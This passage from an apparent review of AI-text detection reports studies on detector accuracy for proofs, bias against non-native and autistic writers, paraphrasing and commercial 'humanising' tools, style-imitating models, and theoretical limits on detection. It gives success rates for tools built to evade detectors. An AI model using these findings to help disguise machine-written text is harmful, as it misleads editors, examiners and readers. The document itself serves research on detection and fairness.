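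The researchers took proofs and paragraphs of ordinary prose from papers written between 2019 and 2021. For each passage, they gave a model the rest of the paper and asked it to write the missing part in the same style. They used 15 models, including five leading commercial ones. They then trained detectors on three forms of the passages: the source code that mathematicians type, the plain text that software extracts from a PDF, and a picture of the page. SnapJudge uses the pictures. The table shows the share of the commercial models' passages that each method caught at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

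| Method | Proofs caught | Prose caught |
|---|---|---|
| Simple stylometry, on extracted text | 0% | 0.6% |
| Binoculars, on extracted text | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pangram 4 with an adjusted cut-off, on extracted text | 66% | 87% |
| Detector trained on these passages, on extracted text | 88% | 92% |
| SnapJudge, on page images | 92% | 93% |

Simple stylometry, which had been nearly perfect on Japanese policy comments, was useless here. The passages were probably harder to classify because the models were imitating the style of a particular paper. The standard was also much stricter, allowing a method to wrongly flag only one human passage in a thousand.

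Pangram caught only 32% of the model-generated proofs at its normal cut-off, although it flagged just one of about 3,000 human passages. Its makers had excluded mathematical prompts from their own evaluation, so this result doesn't contradict their published findings. The comparison also favours Huang and colleagues' detectors, which were trained on the same kind of passage. That training seems to matter more than the use of pictures, since their text detector did almost as well as the picture-based SnapJudge. Pangram supported the project with $5,000 of research credits, though the result was unfavourable to the company.

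Equations carry a signal. Detection became harder as the share of mathematics in a passage rose, but the new detectors still caught more than three quarters of the most mathematical passages. When the researchers removed the formulas from the source code or replaced them with a placeholder, the detection rate dropped sharply. Part of that drop may have come from the odd gaps this left in the text. Still, mathematicians can choose their notation and layout, and models seem to make these choices in recognisable ways. Some of the clues were just typing conventions, such as which symbols mark the start of a formula. These conventions differ between models, and the source-code detector lost 11 percentage points on proofs by a model it had never seen, while SnapJudge lost 7.

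Huang and colleagues also tested whether the detectors were responding to mathematical errors. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, judge whether the proofs in 1,100 human–machine pairs were correct. The detectors flagged machine proofs judged correct only a few percentage points less often than those judged incorrect, and they flagged none of the human proofs judged incorrect. They were therefore responding to how a proof was written. Models will not escape detection just by making fewer mistakes, and a referee cannot use a flag to judge whether a proof is correct.

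At these rates, about nine in ten of SnapJudge's flags on proofs would be correct even if only 1% of proofs were machine-written, and the machine-written share is probably well above that by now. The researchers' source-code detector, set to an even stricter cut-off, flagged 17.6% of proofs in a sample of mathematics papers posted in August 2026, up from almost none before 2023. The researchers accept that these detectors can't reliably tell a proof that a model wrote from one that it only polished. The detectors were also trained on research papers, so they may do worse on students' exam answers.

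### Who gets wrongly accused

An average false positive rate can hide a much higher rate for some writers. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 88 essays by American eighth-graders and 91 essays from a Chinese forum, written for TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 5% of the American essays and 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated. 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays were flagged by at least one detector.

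Liang and colleagues proposed that the difference comes from perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is to predict. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler grammar, which makes their next word easier to predict. To test this explanation, the researchers asked ChatGPT to give the TOEFL essays a native speaker's vocabulary, and the share flagged as AI-generated fell to 12%. When they asked it to simplify the American essays, the share rose from 5% to 57%.

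This is good evidence that vocabulary affected those detectors, but the size of the gap is less certain. The samples were small, and the two groups differed in age and task as well as language. Most of the detectors also relied on GPT-2, a model from 2019.

Stowe and colleagues used far more data, about 41,700 essays by American school students, including 10,664 by English learners. Most of their 16 detectors gave learners' essays higher machine scores, but the effect was usually small. Only four detectors showed a bias that was both statistically clear and large enough to matter by the researchers' standard. Those four were mediocre or worse at telling machine text from human text, with AUROCs from 0.26 to 0.81. The best detector, Desklib, had an AUROC of 0.994, and its average scores for learners and other students differed by only 0.001. More accurate detectors may therefore also be fairer,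 at least on this kind of essay.

Other differences were less consistent. Most detectors were slightly less likely to flag economically disadvantaged students, while learners who were not white were flagged more often than white learners. The study's human judges showed no significant bias against any group, but their accuracy was only between 45% and 53%. The researchers may have underestimated the bias against learners because they adjusted for perplexity when estimating it. If learners are flagged because their writing has low perplexity, that adjustment removes part of the effect.

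*Style as a Confound* compares manuscripts by non-native academics with the same manuscripts after a professional editor corrected them, which avoids comparing different groups of people. One of the researchers works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the documents. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, editing reduced one trained detector's false positive rate from 17% to 8%, but raised that of Fast-DetectGPT, which relies on how predictable the text is, from 25% to 32%. A scholar who pays for editing to avoid suspicion may therefore be more likely to be wrongly flagged, depending on which detector the journal uses.

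Binoculars wrongly flagged almost none of these manuscripts, but it also caught only about one in a thousand of the commercial models' proofs in Huang and colleagues' test. A detector can treat every group equally by never flagging anything, so a low false-positive rate alone doesn't make it useful to a journal worried about fairness.

Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, ran OpenAI's 2019 detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. The gap persisted when they cut every post to 300 words. However, the gap is only about four posts per thousand, the detector is obsolete, and the researchers could only guess from the forum who was autistic. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said they had been falsely accused of using AI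 for schoolwork. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. Teachers' own suspicions could produce this pattern without any detector.

*BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) compared four open detectors across dialects, ages and other categories. Basu, Zhang and Raheja work for the company that owns Grammarly, a writing assistant with its own AI detector. The results depended on the detector. Two trained detectors, Desklib and RADAR, scored worse on Singaporean English and African American English than on school essays, but also scored worse on short texts in standard American English. A third detector, ZipPy, scored much better on all three kinds of English than on the essays. These scores are hard to turn into rates of false accusation because the paper says that it evaluated the detectors only on human texts, yet some of its figures would be impossible without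 machine texts.

One reason for these uneven results may be that detectors partly measure how typical a text is. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) argues that trained detectors largely pick up the same quality as detectors based on predictability, and that training can't fully remove the resulting bias. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* adds that the conditions people write under may matter as well as who they are. Someone following a strict format tends to write regular, predictable prose, and some groups write under such conditions more often. If so, a native speaker filling in a template may face some of the same risk as a TOEFL candidate.

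Companies say they are reducing the problem. Pangram (2026) reported fewer false positives on non-native English in version 3.3 of its detector. But in announcing that version, it also reported slightly more false positives on human text that has been through Google Translate, which people writing in a second language are especially likely to use.

Requiring two detectors to agree can work well on ordinary web pages, but it may protect these writers less, because detectors can make the same mistakes on their essays. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* ran Binoculars and an open version of Pangram on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022. Both detectors flagged 0.3% of the pages, almost exactly the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. In Liang and colleagues' study, all seven detectors flagged 18 of the essays, whereas unrelated mistakes would have produced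 about three such essays at most. Those 18 essays had especially low perplexity, so the detectors were probably all reacting to the same simple vocabulary.

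## Paraphrasing, AI editing and imitation of a writer's style

Most texts in these detector tests were either written by a person working alone or taken unedited from a model, but many real texts fit neither description. A scholar may have a model polish her paper, a student may reword a chatbot's essay to hide its origin, and a model can imitate a particular person's style. All of these change the wording, which detectors and most readers rely on.

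### What rewording removes

Many of the clues that detectors use are word choices, and paraphrasing changes some of them. If "this multifaceted policy underscores the importance of trust" becomes "the policy shows why trust matters", the telltale words disappear but the claim stays. The change leaves a detector with less evidence without affecting how much reason a referee has to accept the argument.

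Perrone and Romano built their ARB benchmark to measure this loss. They took 1,800 human texts (news articles, stories and web pages) and used four small open models to make three more versions of each: a new text on the same topic, a rewording of that new text, and a rewording of the human original. The table shows the share of each version that three detectors caught when set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts.

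| Detector | Model's own text | Model's text, reworded by the same model | Human text, reworded by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 94% | 83% | 15% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91% | 78% | 31% |
| RADAR | 67% | 65% | 12% |

A model supplied the final wording in all three columns, so model wording alone does not make a text easy to detect. Some feature of the human original apparently survives rewording, perhaps its choice of details or their order. Perrone and Romano warn that the models also changed the human texts much more than they changed their own, which could account for part of the gap. That isn't obvious, though, because heavier rewording also puts more of the model's words into a human text.

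The strict cut-off makes the drop look more dramatic. On reworded human text, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell only from 0.99 to 0.87, while the share it caught fell from 91% to 31%. If the detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width, removing only about half of the distance between typical human and machine scores would produce that fall.

### When rewriting adds clues

Rewriting can also make machine text easier to detect. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) had a small model rewrite 200 machine-written answers from each of two collections, first lightly and then heavily, and tested five trained detectors on both collections. After light rewriting, AUROC rose in nine of the ten comparisons. In the tenth, their table shows a drop from 0.990 to 0.951, although they write that AUROC never fell. They suggest that the small model added its own patterns to those already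 in the text.

That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Some of the increases were tiny, such as 0.990 to 0.991, and one detector started out little better than guessing on one of the collections. Heavy rewriting lowered AUROC in eight of the ten comparisons, but AUROC stayed above 0.85 in all eight. The benchmark does not report how many rewritten texts each detector caught at a low false positive rate, and ARB shows that a detector with an AUROC of 0.87 can still miss many texts.

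The effect also depends on the detector. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) had models redraft 92 passages by US federal agencies in a deliberately stereotyped AI style. They then ran the drafts through an open "humanising" model, built to make machine text read as human. Humanising lowered the AUROC from 0.94 to 0.86 for Jev, a general-purpose model that the researchers asked who had written each text. It raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.65 for Binoculars and from 0.57 to 0.69 for Fast-DetectGPT.

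Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT had therefore barely been able to tell the drafts from the human originals in the first place. On drafts by models from 2026, both scored below 0.4, so they tended to rate the human passages as more machine-like than the drafts. The researchers do not know why. Jev did far better, but at its normal cut-off it misclassified 24% of the human originals as AI.

### Readers compared with software

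Russell and colleagues ran several detectors on the articles that their five experienced users judged. The table shows the share of machine-generated articles caught. Each column covers 30 articles, so one article changes the share by about three percentage points.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, reworded | o1-Pro | o1-Pro, humanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experienced users | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
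| Pangram | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 100% | 77% | 47% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 100% | 57% | 87% | 23% |
| Binoculars | 100% | 60% | 73% | 7% |

Performance dropped the most for the two detectors that rely on predictability. Binoculars did worse on reworded machine text here than in ARB, where it caught 83%. The studies used different models, cut-offs and lengths of text, and GPT-4o reworded its articles one sentence at a time, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

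The readers seem to have stayed accurate because they could switch from one clue to another. In a third of their correct explanations for reworded articles, they mentioned the quotations, which kept the same format and often came at the end of every paragraph, patterns that rewording single sentences does not change. When o1-Pro avoided the vocabulary on their list, they mentioned vocabulary less often (in 42% of correct explanations, down from 57%) but still reached the right verdict as a group.

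The readers may also know more than they can write down. Russell and colleagues gave GPT-4o the readers' guidebook and used it as a detector. It caught at least 80% of o1-Pro's ordinary articles but only 3% of the humanised ones, which o1-Pro had written to avoid the clues in the guidebook. But GPT-4o may just be worse at detection than the readers, since it did just as badly on humanised articles without the guidebook.

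Pangram's 90% detection rate on humanised articles does not hold for every humanising method. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* ran model-edited and model-written research abstracts through one commercial humanising tool, after which Pangram and GPTZero flagged fewer than 4% of them. The abstracts were much shorter than Russell and colleagues' articles, and the tool's maker had designed it to defeat detectors. The study used Pangram 3.2, and version 4 may do better.

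Humanising tools also differ greatly in how well they evade detectors. Wang, Zhu and Chen examined 11 commercial tools using the published scores of seven commercial detectors. The average probability the detectors assigned to a text being human ranged from 13% for the least successful tool to 96% for the most successful. No human readers judged the texts in either study, so it is unclear whether experienced users would recognise the output of the best tools.

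### What humanising does to facts

Wang, Zhu and Chen found that humanising tools, which are supposed to change only a text's wording, often change its content too. They checked whether numbers, names and passages in quotation marks survived humanising. Of the 33 machine-written source texts, 20 contained at least one such detail. Each of the 11 tools changed or dropped something in at least 35% of those 20 texts, and the worst did so in 65%.

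The tools preserved quotations worst, and none kept more than four of the 15 quoted passages word for word. Nine of the passages, however, were things like sample lines for asking a manager for a promotion rather than statements by real people, and rewording those does no harm. With quotations left out, the tools altered a number or name in 11% to 58% of texts, and ten of the 11 tools did so in at least a fifth.

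The checking program sometimes flagged alterations that were not real and sometimes missed changes of meaning. A second AI system judged 26 of 31 sampled alterations to be real. In one text, advice to rest two or three days before an event became advice to take it easy the day before, but the program passed the change because the number two appeared elsewhere in the text.

The open humanising model did better on the federal passages, where it kept at least 97% of the numbers and names. It still reworded at least 12 of 18 quoted passages, although it was instructed to keep every quotation unchanged. Of the 18 quoted passages, 13 were statements by named people.

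Editors and examiners can therefore check quotations and figures against their sources without knowing who or what wrote the text. A false quotation or a wrong figure is a fault whoever wrote it, but it is weak evidence of humanising, because people misquote too. There was also no reliable sign that the tools best at evading detectors altered the most facts, so a text with all its facts intact could still have been through one of them.

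### From light editing to full drafting

Many texts mix human and machine work without any attempt to hide it. Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, tested five degrees of AI involvement. They took the introductions of 30 pre-ChatGPT papers on healthcare simulation, such as training clinicians with staged emergencies. GPT-4o then made four more versions of each introduction: one with corrected spelling and punctuation, one edited more heavily, one written from the human author's main points, and one written from the title alone.

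Three free detectors estimated what percentage of each text was AI-generated. The table shows their average estimates.

| Version | ZeroGPT | Phrasly | Grammarly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human original | 7% | 6% | 2% |
| Light AI editing | 20% | 25% | 3% |
| Heavy AI editing | 43% | 45% | 12% |
| AI text from the author's points | 90% | 86% | 63% |
| AI text from the title alone | 93% | 92% | 50% |

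The estimates rose with the amount of machine wording. They barely differed between an introduction that followed the author's own points and one that GPT-4o made up from a title, and Grammarly's detector rated the first as more machine-written. An editor who cares whether the authors did their own thinking would want to treat the two cases very differently.

Five specialists in healthcare simulation also tried to identify which of the five versions they were reading. They were right 19% of the time, and guessing would have given 20%. This score gives no credit to someone who notices editing but mistakes heavy for light, but the specialists did no better at the extremes. They labelled 13 of the 30 human originals as entirely AI-generated, and only three of the 30 introductions that actually were. With five raters this may be partly chance, but some of them seem to have taken polished AI prose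 as a sign of a human author, as the Czech readers did.

### Whether a lightly edited text counts as machine-written

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* argues that flagging a lightly edited human text is a mistake. The researchers had a Google model polish 642 published abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the polished abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Neither flagged any of the unpolished abstracts from 2013 to 2015. The researchers argue that an author who uses AI for permitted language editing now runs a greater risk than someone who cheats and uses a humanising tool. They tested only one such tool, so the comparison might not hold for others, but honest authors who use AI for editing risk being flagged either way.

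Under Desai and colleagues' broader definition, the same flags are correct, and GPTZero's failure is that it missed more than half of the polished abstracts. The abstract study counts these flags as correct when it measures how much machine text the detectors miss, but as false positives when it measures the risk to honest authors.

One way to make the choice explicit is to set a minimum share of machine wording. Perrone and Romano describe a proposal by Dycke and colleagues, who call this minimum $\tau$. A text counts as AI-generated if

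$$\frac{\text{tokens written by the model}}{\text{all tokens}} \geq \tau$$

If a model supplied 30 of an abstract's 200 tokens, or 15%, the abstract counts as AI-generated when the threshold $\tau$ is 10% and as human when $\tau$ is 50%. Most collections of test texts don't include a value for $\tau$, so two detectors can label the same edited abstract differently and both be correct by their own standards.

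Even with $\tau$ settled, the share is weak evidence of who did the thinking. If a model rewords every sentence of a scholar's argument, it supplies nearly all of the tokens but none of the reasons. Its share of a long review may be only 2% when it adds a decisive objection in 20 words. A journal that permits language editing but requires the arguments to be the author's own therefore can't enforce its rule with this kind of detector at any threshold.

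Among unpolished abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology. Greater use of AI in theology seems a more likely explanation for most of this difference than bias against theologians' writing. The researchers link higher scores to long words and academic vocabulary, but theologians also used long words from 2013 to 2015, and Pangram flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from those years.

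### Imitating one author

A model can also imitate a particular writer's style. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions and sample passages. They also trained a separate version of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

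Pangram flagged 97% of the passages from the ordinary models and 3% of those from the specially trained ones. GPTZero flagged 91% of the first group and none of the second. Neither detector flagged any human passages. Each specially trained model contributed only one passage, so the 3% is one passage out of 30. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 17%, but the drop is still far too large to be chance.

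These models were trained only to write like a novelist, not to avoid detection, and this training seems to have removed most of the assistant's habits that detectors rely on. This fits Anand and colleagues' finding that Pangram rarely flags base models, which lack those habits.

The trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and machine passages without knowing which was which. The table shows how often they chose the machine passage. The figures for ordinary models are converted from the paper's odds ratios.

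| | Ordinary models | Models trained on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to the author's style, trained writers | 29% | 74% |
| Closer to the author's style, general readers | 51% | 80% |
| Better written, trained writers | 27% | 58% |
| Better written, general readers | 57% | 70% |

Trained writers clearly preferred the human passages to those from ordinary models, but not to those from models trained on the author's books. They also tended to reject the passages that Pangram scored as most machine-like, while general readers did not. An experienced literary editor might therefore have rejected the ordinary models' work on quality alone, but would probably have accepted much of the specially trained models' work.

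These results are limited evidence about detection. The human passages were also imitations, so the models beat other imitators, not Han Kang herself. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked which passage was better, not which one a machine had written, and a reader can prefer a passage while suspecting that a machine wrote it. However, they cite reporting in the *New Yorker* that accomplished novelists struggled to tell such imitations from human writing.

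A model can learn a lot about a person's writing style from one short sample. In *Beating the Style Detector*, Maier, Zaiss and Bayer (2026) reused data from an earlier experiment with 81 people. Each person had written two short texts unaided, such as a thank-you letter or wedding vows, and edited four drafts by OpenAI's o4-mini to sound more like themselves. Maier and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 one of each person's unaided texts as a sample and had the models write their own versions of the four edited texts from scratch.

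A program that measures writing style then compared everything with the person's other unaided text. If $s$ is a text's similarity to that target, $s_{\text{draft}}$ is the similarity of the o4-mini draft and $s_{\text{own}}$ is the similarity between the person's own two texts, the share of the gap that a text closes is

$$\frac{s - s_{\text{draft}}}{s_{\text{own}} - s_{\text{draft}}}$$

The researchers also trained a classifier to separate each kind of text from unaided human writing, and tested it on writers who were not in the training data.

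| | Similarity | Share of gap closed | Classifier's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini draft | 0.498 | 0% | 0.999 |
| Draft after the person edited it | 0.546 | 24% | 0.971 |
| Opus 4.7 imitation | 0.643 | 71% | 0.952 |
| GPT-5.5 imitation | 0.649 | 75% | 0.931 |
| The person's own other text | 0.701 | 100% | |

The models matched people's styles more closely than the people themselves did when editing a machine's draft. The comparison is not a fair test of writing skill, because the people started from a draft in someone else's style, while the models started from a sample of the right one. The result still matters for oversight, because the classifier separated the drafts people had edited from unaided writing slightly more easily than it separated the models' imitations.

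A text can be close to a person's style and still be recognisable as a machine's, because similarity summarises the whole style, while a classifier needs only one consistent difference. For GPT-5.5, that difference was mostly length, which on its own gave an AUROC of 0.88. Length was almost useless for detecting Opus 4.7's imitations, so the classifier must have used some other difference. A classifier trained only on Opus imitations also recognised GPT-5.5's, with an AUROC of 0.91, so the two models' imitations share some traits.

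Maier and colleagues' classifier had an advantage over Pangram, which failed almost completely on the literary imitations. The classifier had learned from hundreds of examples of the same kinds of letters by the same models, while Pangram had to judge the literary passages without such preparation. A detector trained on the output of models like Chakrabarty and colleagues' might do much better, but an overseer would have to know that such models were in use and get samples of their output.

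### A limit on every detector

If models keep getting better at imitation, there may come a point where no detector can work. Sadasivan and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit that depends only on how different the two kinds of writing are. They measure the difference with total variation distance, or TV. If $P_M(x)$ is the probability that a model writes the text $x$ and $P_H(x)$ is the probability that a person does, then

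$$\text{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x \left|P_M(x) - P_H(x)\right|$$

TV is 0 if people and models are equally likely to write any given text, and 1 if they never write the same text. It equals one minus the overlap that Schnell used to calculate the lowest possible error rate.

TV is also the largest possible difference between the share of machine texts and the share of human texts in any set of texts we choose. Whatever texts a detector flags, its true positive rate can therefore exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. If the false positive rate is $F$, the true positive rate is at most $F + \text{TV}$, and it can never be more than 1. The area under that line is the highest possible AUROC:

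$$\text{AUROC} \leq \int_0^1 \min(F + \text{TV},\, 1)\, dF = \tfrac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \tfrac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most machine text any detector can catch at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.8 | 0.980 | 81% |

The limit applies to human readers and to every detector, including ones not yet invented. It doesn't show how large TV is now or whether it will shrink, because nobody can list the probabilities of all possible texts. But if a detector reaches a given AUROC, TV must be at least $1 - \sqrt{2(1 - \text{AUROC})}$. Maier and colleagues' classifier scored 0.931 on GPT-5.5's imitations, so for those short letters TV was at least about 0.63, leaving aside sampling error.

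TV does not necessarily shrink as models become more capable. Reinhart and colleagues found that assistant training moved Llama 3's prose away from human writing. The literary imitations suggest that training a model to imitate one person's writing can move its prose back. TV therefore depends on the model, its training and its instructions, so a single value for "AI text" would mean little.

### More text from the same writer

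Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) responded to an early version of this result in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*. They accept the limit but point out that a detector can judge several texts together. If an overseer can collect many independent texts from one source, the limit depends on the TV distance between whole collections, which approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collection grows, provided that the two kinds of writing differ at all.

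Suppose a phrase appears in 55% of a model's forum posts and 45% of people's posts. If the posts differ in no other way, TV for one post is 0.1. The table shows approximately how well a moderator could tell a model's account from a person's by counting how many of the account's posts contain the phrase.

| Posts from the account | AUROC | Machine accounts caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
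| 1 | 0.55 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.92 | 38% |
| 400 | 0.998 | 95% |

*Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024), a survey of detection methods, notes that joining separate posts by the same author makes detection easier. Longer texts help for the same reason, but less than the table suggests, because the sentences of one essay share a subject and style and so aren't independent. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), another survey, says that Chakraborty and colleagues' mathematics also covers text whose parts aren't independent.

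Both results are correct, and which one matters depends on how much text the overseer can collect. The reply is more relevant to a moderator who can read hundreds of posts from an established account, or a researcher who can keep questioning a website they suspect of running a chatbot. An editor with one referee report, or an examiner with only one exam answer, faces the limit for a text of that length. A moderator is in the same position when an operator posts 500 comments under 500 names, unless the moderator can work out that the accounts belong together.

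Pooling also assumes that all the texts have the same origin. If a student wrote most of the term's essays and used a model for one, combining them would make that one hard to detect.

A more serious difficulty is that the proof assumes an honest person's posts are independent samples of human writing in general, when they are samples of one person's habits. Someone who uses the phrase in 55% of her posts looks exactly like the model. Reading 400 of her posts instead of one would wrongly make the moderator nearly certain, rather than slightly suspicious, that a model wrote them. Comparing the account's recent posts with its posts from before ChatGPT would guard against this mistake, but would also make it easier for a model that imitates the account's owner to pass.

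## Telling who had the ideas from who wrote the words

In May 2026 the Commonwealth Short Story Prize announced its five regional winners, and the literary magazine *Granta*, which had no part in choosing them, published their stories. Scroll.in reports that the writer and researcher Nabeel S. Qureshi then pointed to passages in one of them, "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, as typical of ChatGPT. *Granta*'s publisher, Rausing (2026), said the magazine had shown the story to Claude and asked whether it was AI-generated. Claude's answer was that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", but that a few oddly specific passages didn't fit the pattern, and that any "human core" was concentrated there.

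Nazir insisted that the story was his own work. Brittle Paper's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize Clears Regional Winners of AI Use* (2026) reports that the Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, discussed the writing process with all five winners, examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents, consulted the judges, and cleared everyone. Nazir then won the overall prize from 7,806 entries, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026). In August the organisers suspended the 2027 competition because of the trouble over AI.

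Desai and colleagues argue that *Granta* asked Claude a few months too early but was not naive to ask, because the newest general-purpose models now match specialised detectors. This supports the general method more than Claude's particular answer. In their tests, the Claude models available in mid-May, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, correctly identified who wrote the prose in about 84% of documents. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, did so in 92%. Even a very accurate model can be wrong about one story, and Claude saw only the finished text, whereas the Foundation could examine drafts.

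*Granta*'s question also combined two issues, because a story "not produced unaided" might contain a model's sentences, a model's plot or both. Rewording and imitation, covered in the previous section, disguise who wrote the sentences. Someone who asks a model for an argument and then writes it up alone needs neither, because the text contains no machine prose to find.

### How IdeaLens separates ideas from wording

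In *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to identify the source of a text's ideas without using the original wording. Its input is an outline, an ordered list in which each item has a role and a short description of the content. For example, one newspaper opinion piece became 17 items, starting with an "event account" of a Treasury announcement and an "evaluation" of the market's reaction.

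To train such a detector, the researchers needed many texts labelled by who had the ideas, but no large collection of that kind exists. They instead used labels for who wrote the words. They took a million English web documents of at least 500 words that the detector Pangram had classified as entirely human or entirely AI, and assumed that whoever wrote the words also had the ideas. This assumption is sometimes wrong, since some of the "human" documents may present a model's ideas.

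Google's Gemini models then turned each document into an outline and reworded the outline so that phrases from the original could not reveal its author. Pangram classified 8.5% of the outline text from human documents as human before the rewording and 0.3% afterwards. Because so little of the original wording is left, a classifier trained on these outlines has to predict the labels mainly from the ideas. As a control, the researchers trained a second detector, ProseLens, on the full text of the same documents, with the same labels.

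The two detectors gave very different results when a model wrote from a human plan. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models wrote new documents using prompts that ranged from a bare topic to a full outline of an existing human document. The table shows the share of these documents that each detector flagged.

| | Bare topic | Full human outline |
|---|---|---|
| IdeaLens | 95% | 7% |
| ProseLens | at least 86% | 87% |
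| Pangram | at least 86% | 92% |

When the plans came from AI documents instead, IdeaLens flagged more than 96% of the results, however detailed the prompt was. So it was responding to whether a human or an AI had made the plan, not just to how detailed the plan was. However, the test favours IdeaLens, because the fullest prompts contained the same kind of outline it was trained on. Someone who asks a model to write up a few rough notes supplies much less than that.

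IdeaLens relies far more on the content of the items than on their arrangement. Shuffling the items or removing their role labels left its AUROC at 0.993, while the role labels alone gave only 0.601. The linguistics student recognised Claude's introductions by the structure of the argument, but research introductions follow an unusually fixed order.

Rajendhran and colleagues also analysed which kinds of content IdeaLens treats as human or machine. It associates people with details that affect the author's point. For example, one human reviewer complained that a camera's battery and memory card share a hatch that a tripod blocks. A machine-written review contained praise for a speaker's "premium audio fidelity", which could describe almost any speaker. IdeaLens also associates machines with claims that go beyond the evidence and with reviews that mention no drawbacks.

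### Fifty stories written from a model's plans

The hardest case to test is a person writing up a model's ideas, because existing collections contained almost no examples. Rajendhran and colleagues therefore made TwiceTold, a set of 50 short stories. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 50 stories of about 500 words, and the researchers reduced each to an outline. Seventeen computer science graduate students and faculty then wrote their own stories from the outlines without seeing the originals. They wrote in person, which made it harder to use AI secretly.

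IdeaLens flagged 68% of the human-written stories, while Pangram flagged 8% and ProseLens none. Desai and colleagues later used the same stories to test general-purpose models. They prompted each model to judge the ideas and the prose separately and to estimate how much AI contributed to each. An estimate of at least half counts as a flag. They ran 72 models on a sample of 860 documents, and ten of those models on 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets. The table shows how often IdeaLens and several models attributed the ideas in the 860-document sample to AI.

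| | Machine ideas in human prose (50 stories) | Human ideas in machine prose (294 documents) | Human ideas in human prose (229 documents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98% | 0.7% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 72% | 3.4% | 0% |
| IdeaLens | 68% | 6.6% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 4.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 62% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30% | 2.0% | 0.4% |

Every figure in the first column comes from the same 50 stories. Fable 5.2 got 49 right and Argon got 15. If the stories were independent, Fable's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 90% to nearly 100%, and Argon's from 19% to 44%. This gap is too large to be chance, but the order of the middle four rows could easily change with another 50 stories.

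A high score in that column also proves little without the other two. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, got 98% too, but on the full set of documents it attributed the ideas to a machine in 15% of fully human texts and in 51% of human texts that a model had written up or edited. Fable 5.2's result is impressive because the model almost never attributed human ideas to a machine.

These stories may still have been unusually easy for Fable 5.2. It recognised machine ideas in 98% of them but in only 89% of the fully machine-written documents, which came from many genres and models. Having a person rewrite a text is unlikely to make its ideas easier to trace to a machine, so the plots that GPT-5.6 Sol invents for 500-word stories are probably particularly recognisable.

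TwiceTold also contains no stories that the same 17 people planned themselves, which would be an important comparison. The human-planned texts in the table came from other writers and included essays and web pages. A model might therefore have learned to identify the machine-planned stories by something other than their ideas, such as how a computer scientist writes fiction to order. Asking the same people to also write from their own plans would settle this.

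### False positives and progress since 2024

On 9,687 English texts reliably known to be human, Gemini 4 Carbon never attributed the ideas to a machine. GPT-6.1 Sol did so for 0.05% of them, Opus 5.5 for 0.07% and IdeaLens for 0.21%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model, did much worse, at 1.5%. Desai and colleagues left Fable 5.2 out of this test because of its cost. It had no false positives on 229 human documents, but with a sample that small its true rate could still be as high as 1.3%.

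In a competition as large as the Commonwealth prize, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.05% would wrongly flag about four honest writers, and one with a rate of 1.3% would flag about 100. The actual rate for these entrants is unknown, and none of the 24 datasets is devoted to Caribbean English. Rausing worried that an AI's criticism of Commonwealth writers might reflect bias.

General-purpose models have become much better in two years at telling both who had the ideas and who wrote the words. OpenAI's GPT-4o from August 2024 got both judgments right 27% of the time, averaged over the four combinations of human and machine ideas and prose. Guessing would get 25%. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, reached 59%, and Fable 5.2 reached 91%. The best open model reached 63%. Accuracy closely tracked the models' general ability, so it will probably keep improving without anyone training them for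 detection.

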